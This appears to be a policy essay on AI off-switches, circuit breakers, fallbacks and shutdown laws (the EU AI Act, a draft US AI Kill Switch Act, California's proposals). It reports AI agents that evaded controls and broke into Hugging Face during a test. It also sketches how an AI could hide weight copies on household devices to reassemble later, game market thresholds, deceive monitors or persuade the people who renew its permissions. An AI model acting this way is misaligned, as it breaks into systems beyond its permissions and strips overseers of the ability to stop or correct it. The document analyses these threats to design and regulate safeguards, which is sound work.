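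These pessimistic findings apply to a country acting alone against an AI that has spread worldwide. Vermeer left local measures out of the study, but thinks that cutting power to a data-centre cluster or a region would probably be better where authorities can identify the target. Planning with other countries beforehand would also provide more options than improvising in a crisis.

### Automatic breakers and planned escalation

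An accident and an adversary call for different stops. If two purchasing agents keep raising their orders in response to each other, pausing both ends the loop, and people can restart them once they have fixed the cause. If an agent is trying to avoid control, the same pause may only teach it what triggers the switch. This is the reason for Gruetzemacher's distinction between automatic circuit breakers and planned escalation. He grades both by how much they disrupt critical infrastructure:

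| Class | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little disruption | Automated kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production |

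A circuit breaker acts without waiting for approval and should be easy to reset. If the breaker fails, Gruetzemacher wants it to disconnect the system rather than leave it running. He generally advises against triggering Class 2 shutdowns automatically, because a false alarm could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

In an escalation, by contrast, people with the necessary authority approve each step and maintain it until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher illustrates the danger of lifting restrictions before finding hidden copies of the AI. In the example, an AI splits its weights among many household devices before a shutdown and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the AI, which now has information about how the first response worked.

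Responders may not know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. The July agents were trying to pass a test, which makes their behaviour look like an accident, but they also evaded controls and left tools that other agents later used. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart is important and leaves it to future work. A sensible compromise would be to let the automatic breaker act first, then treat the system as an adversary during the restart, checking for hidden copies and unknown accounts. His proposed diagnostic "safe mode" for restarting systems would suit these checks.

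### Tiered halts in markets of agents

If agents from thousands of companies trade with one another, no single company can stop a runaway series of transactions. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that these agents trade in a controlled market with automatic circuit breakers. Monitors would watch for a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The market could respond by raising the cost of each transaction, then limiting how often particular agents may act, and finally pausing all non-essential activity. Trading would resume after analysts had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

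To give an example with invented numbers, a market that normally handles 1,000 transactions a minute might charge an extra fee above 3,000, slow the busiest agents above 10,000 and pause above 30,000. Because the measures at the lower levels are mild, a false alarm does little harm, so the market can act early. The operator also has to decide in advance which transactions are essential, because an automatic pause that stopped a hospital's oxygen orders along with speculative trading would itself cause harm.

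Stock exchanges have used tiered trading halts for decades. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. In January 2016 China introduced similar rules with limits of 5% and 7%. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators suspended the scheme. Many observers thought traders had triggered the halts sooner by rushing to sell before them. AI agents that knew a market's thresholds could do the same much faster, or spread their activity across many accounts to stay below the thresholds.

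The proposal would defend against this by hiding details of the monitoring from the agents and by tying each agent's identity to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create. Neither defence would help with agents that trade outside the market. *Distributional AGI Safety* also recognises that each connection to the real economy makes the market more valuable but adds another way for harm to spread beyond it. Developers are only starting to explore such controls.

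### Falling back to a weaker model

The more a shutdown would cost, the less likely anyone is to order it. Suppose a shutdown would cost $10 billion and, if the alarm is real, prevent $200 billion of harm. It is worth ordering if the alarm is more than 5% likely to be real. If preparation reduces the cost to $2 billion, the threshold falls to 1%, and people can act on much weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher argues similarly for preparing supplies of food, medicine and power, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm from it to be manageable. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter a system from trying to take control.

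A safe fallback can make a shutdown less disruptive. It is a tested plan for replacing a dangerous model with a weaker but more trustworthy one, or with ordinary software and staff. If a company used a leading model to detect intruders and the developer learned that the model might be helping the intruders, the developer could redirect the company's requests to an older model and adjust the prompts to suit it. The company would call in extra security staff. Hospitals keep backup generators for the same reason. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt work around the world.

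A fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose a hospital's AI system checks 1,000 prescriptions an hour. After it is stopped, an older model can reliably check 900 an hour and pharmacists can check another 60, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. The hospital could call in more pharmacists, but it would have to know these figures beforehand. A utility might return to the control software it used before AI, if somebody still knew how to run it.

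The weaker model may also share the fault. If both models learned the same unwanted behavior from similar training data, or both run in software that an intruder controls, switching to the weaker one would achieve little. A critical service therefore needs at least one fallback that doesn't depend on the same developer or the same model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its older models kept running, but switching to them would have helped little if the problem had been in software that all of them used.

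### What survives a gain in capability

Some limits apply no matter how capable an AI system is. A model can't run on a chip without power. Forging a digital signature with a common key length takes about 2^128 steps using the best methods known for ordinary computers. A billion machines, each performing a trillion steps a second, would need about ten billion years. Gruetzemacher wants security to rest on such limits, so that an AI seeking control would have to use less certain methods, such as persuading people.

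Sienicki and Sienicki describe the broader problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They caution that a growing gap doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate, since a safeguard may have a large margin. A locked breaker, for example, works just as well after the model improves, while a filter that must recognise suspicious behaviour is more likely to need replacing with each new model.

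Expiring permissions stop a system only if someone decides to withhold the next permission, but they don't require anyone to predict what the system will do or find every copy of it. Renewal would normally be automatic, so a deceptive system would only have to keep everything looking ordinary. If the people who control renewal became suspicious, the system could try to persuade them that they were mistaken. Requiring several people to approve a renewal would make this harder, especially if they got their information from different sources.

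Capability growth also makes copies easier to hide. If developers learn to run a given level of ability on fewer chips, a system that once needed a data centre may fit on a few older machines without security blocks. Companies may also become more dependent on their most capable models as they give them work that no fallback can do. Today's leading models will later serve as fallbacks, which should help, but only in organisations that keep using them often enough to know that they work.

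### The off-switch as a target

Criminals and hostile governments could use a switch that stops every AI system to commit sabotage or extortion. The switch could also fail by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand, which took days. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes a legal requirement for such switches, arguing that they would cause a catastrophe.

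This is a serious objection to a single master switch. A quorum helps, but it can't protect equally well against theft and sabotage. If five parties hold shares of the key for a keep-alive chip, the number of signatures required determines which attack is easier:

| Signatures needed | Parties an attacker must control to keep chips running | Parties an attacker must disable to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
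| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

A high requirement makes it harder for a rogue system to obtain licences but easier for a saboteur to cut everyone off. Designers can limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys, as Petrie suggests, so that one theft or loss affects only part of the supply. Longer licences would also give people more time to respond to sabotage, but stopping the AI would take longer.

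The objection is much weaker against many separate switches. A cloud company can already suspend its customers' accounts, and so can an attacker who takes over its systems. A breaker that works only by hand inside one building adds little to that risk. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt an incident, and narrow switches also give an attacker less to gain.

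A switch that can only stop a system is also safer to install than one that can read its data or change its instructions. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to steal data or alter computations, but notes that owners who keep their data centres off the internet for secrecy may worry about sending out even the nonces, which are about 10 kilobytes. An attacker could still use a stop-only switch to shut down a hospital's AI system, so the hospital needs a fallback whether the stop comes from a regulator, a thief or a mistake.

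## What laws and bills require of an off-switch

Few laws require a company to have an off-switch or let officials order the company to use it. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements. None fully specifies how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

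Seven out of forty is a rough measure because it gives an EU regulation that applies in 27 countries the same weight as a voluntary guideline that binds nobody. The finding about content is more useful, and readers can check it by asking of each text what evidence triggers a stop, who decides and how quickly, whether anyone tests the mechanism beforehand, and when the system may restart.

### The EU's stop button

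The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help run electricity networks. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

The company that supplies the system has to build this in, and the organisation that uses it has to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 does not say when they should press the button, but Article 26 partly does. An organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. A national authority can also order a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system within 15 working days at most. That may be fast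 enough for a biased hiring tool, but it is far too slow for a failure like Knight Capital's.

Perez objects that stop requirements of this kind rarely specify what counts as a safe state, how to deal with a system that resists, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The safe state is easy to identify for a hiring tool, because applications can wait until staff read them. Halting a system that balances supply and demand on a power grid, however, could itself black out customers, and the Act does not define "safe state". It requires suppliers to carry out general testing of high-risk systems but does not require anyone to rehearse stopping them.

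The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission has a separate power to make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, so the procedure is closer to a product recall than an emergency stop.

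### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu calls for "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as in committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

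The sponsor's draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill was introduced, applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A company is covered if it sells access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that has raised billions from investors but sells little would therefore be exempt, however capable its models. The computing threshold could also cover fewer systems as prices fall. If computing prices halved, a system that had needed $150 million worth of computing would need only $75 million worth and might no longer be covered, though it would be just as dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security, which would run the scheme, would have to update both definitions every year and could correct for this.

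Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It could decide not to require such a fallback.

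Officials could order a stop once they determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
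- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or obtaining its own weights without permission

Officials could act only after the incident had happened, so a dangerous ability alone would not be enough. The June order against Anthropic would probably not have qualified, since the government's concern was that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials could still act before anyone was hurt if, for instance, a system had deceived its monitor.

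The list also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That might exclude an attack like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the exercise was still structured testing, which the draft does not define. The July attack prompted the bill, so the bill should make clear whether another attack like it would count.

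The trigger is otherwise very broad. The fourth kind of incident includes a system altering its safety restrictions without authorisation. Each of the very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started helper agents without permission checks might qualify. The government's response would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a minor case should not lead to a shutdown.

Under the draft bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a stop but would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Those two would have only an advisory role, although Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes all three as able to order a stop. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, all "as soon as practicable". The draft sets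 no deadline in minutes or hours for the stop itself.

An appeal would not suspend the order. Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary then has five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. A mistaken order could last a week before the secretary had to respond. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

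A company that disobeys an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the fine and keep running, though the government could also sue to make it comply.

The draft does less to ensure that the switch would work. Officials must verify through an audit or inspection that a company has carried out an order, but the draft doesn't require a test before the first emergency. It calls for published, voluntary standards on shutting systems down. If a "technical defect" causes a violation, the company has 30 days from discovering the defect to fix it without penalty. A company whose shutdown command failed in an emergency might therefore escape a fine by repairing it within that time.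 This leniency makes some sense, since companies that risk a fine for every fault may avoid looking for faults. But it should be paired with compulsory tests, which would reveal hidden failures.

The draft also does not specify how a shutdown ends. An order has no expiry date, and the draft lists no conditions that would entitle the company to restart. Perez sees the staged return of Anthropic's models after the June order as an example of the structured reopening that current stop provisions almost entirely omit.

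### California's order and recommendations

California came close to requiring an off-switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

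Newsom signed an order on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that it revived parts of the vetoed bill. The order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cites among its reasons AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. It led to a panel of four outside experts. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the proposals for them to consider, including a compulsory emergency shutoff for the most advanced models and independent assessors working inside AI companies.

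California released its recommendations on 18 November. They would require companies to have independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to a CalMatters report in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This improves on the federal draft, because a demonstration can expose a fault before an emergency does. A company would learn far more from stopping a busy system with helper agents and a standby than from stopping one idle copy, which would be an easy way to pass.

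The people judging the demonstration may not be fully independent of the company. Rif Saurous, a staff member at METR, told a state senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies that work with them. Under the recommendations, the state could revoke the licences of auditors who were not independent enough, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

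The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. This protects companies that cooperate, but it creates a delay like the one before June's formal order to Anthropic. A statute could shorten the delay by limiting how long a company has to respond before the state may step in.

California would also cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. If the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June under the 15-day limit or about 28 May under the 48-hour limit, both well before the attack on Hugging Face. However, a reporting deadline helps only if staff recognise what they have seen, and in early July OpenAI's leaders still did not understand what the team had seen.

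None of this is law, but legislators can propose new bills when they return on 7 December. In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to work with legislators from January to put "real shutdown authority into law".

The three texts answer the questions about a reliable stop as follows:

| Question | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | California's recommendations |
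|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | Reason to think that the system presents a risk | A covered incident that has already occurred | An emergency in which the company fails to act |
| Who decides? | The organisation using the system; national authorities | The secretary of homeland security | The company first, then the state |
| How quickly? | 15 working days at most for an authority's order | No fixed deadline | Immediately, once the state orders it |
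| Is the stop tested? | Only general testing of the system | Audit after an order | Developers must demonstrate it |
| When may the system restart? | No specific rule | No rule | For a future statute to settle |

### Should governments be able to order a stop?

Supporters of these powers argue that companies cannot be left to decide alone whether to withdraw a product, because the company bears the full cost of withdrawing it, while much of the harm from leaving it running falls on other people. Perez's incident data include many cases in which somebody could have stopped a system but did not.

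Supporters can also point out that governments can currently do little to stop an AI system. Perez notes that American state laws on AI require things such as reporting and assessment but don't provide a power to halt a running system. The June order relied on export controls, which govern foreigners' access to technology and were a poor fit for a model that officials considered unsafe in anyone's hands. The government had only voluntary agreements to rely on when it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 that same month, and OpenAI complied under protest. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents. The lawsuit might make companies more careful, but it can't stop a system that is already running.

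Some supporters think an off-switch would help the industry too. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In a precedent that Perez recounts, Congress required interstate railways in 1893 to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. That law gave control of the brakes to the engineer, but the American proposals would also let an official use the off-switch, which is the power critics fear most.

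They worry most that officials will use it wrongly or for political ends. A government could threaten to shut down a company that had criticised it, or favour a competitor, and cite security as a reason not to publish its evidence. The June directive remains unpublished. California's proposal comes from a governor whom many observers expect to run for president and who attacked the current president when presenting it. Even an honest mistake could be expensive, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running when a model they depend on is stopped.

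This is a good argument for limiting the power but a weaker one for having no law, because the June order shows that a government without a power designed for the purpose may improvise one. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The federal draft partly meets that standard, with a proportionality rule, a report to Congress and court review. An automatic expiry date would add a lot of protection with little drawback, since officials could renew the order if they still had evidence of danger.

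Critics also warn that a mandatory off-switch gives attackers a new target. That danger is greatest for a single master switch, which neither American proposal requires. Both would let each company control its own switch, though companies would need a secure way to confirm that an order came from the government.

The last objection, that an off-switch creates a false sense of security, is harder to answer. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but it is harder to ensure that people know what evidence should trigger it and have tried the procedure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate, and that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss of control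 should trigger an emergency response. Lawmakers are under pressure to act anyway. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

Perez would spread the duty more widely, requiring every organisation that controls a point where an agent can be halted to keep a working means of halting it there. Authorities would gain emergency powers over infrastructure such as cloud services, and regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to see the evidence on which a stop depends. Perez also wants fallbacks that do not rely on AI, in case the stop fails. This would be more expensive than regulating a few large developers and would cause more disputes over who should act first.

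It would also cover systems that the other proposals do not, such as the manufacturer's purchasing agent. Buying valves is probably not a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover the manufacturer, because the company uses the model without selling access to it, and California's recommendations address developers. An order to the model's developer would not help, since the developer controls neither copy. The two cloud providers could stop both copies within minutes, but none of the three texts requires them to be ready to.
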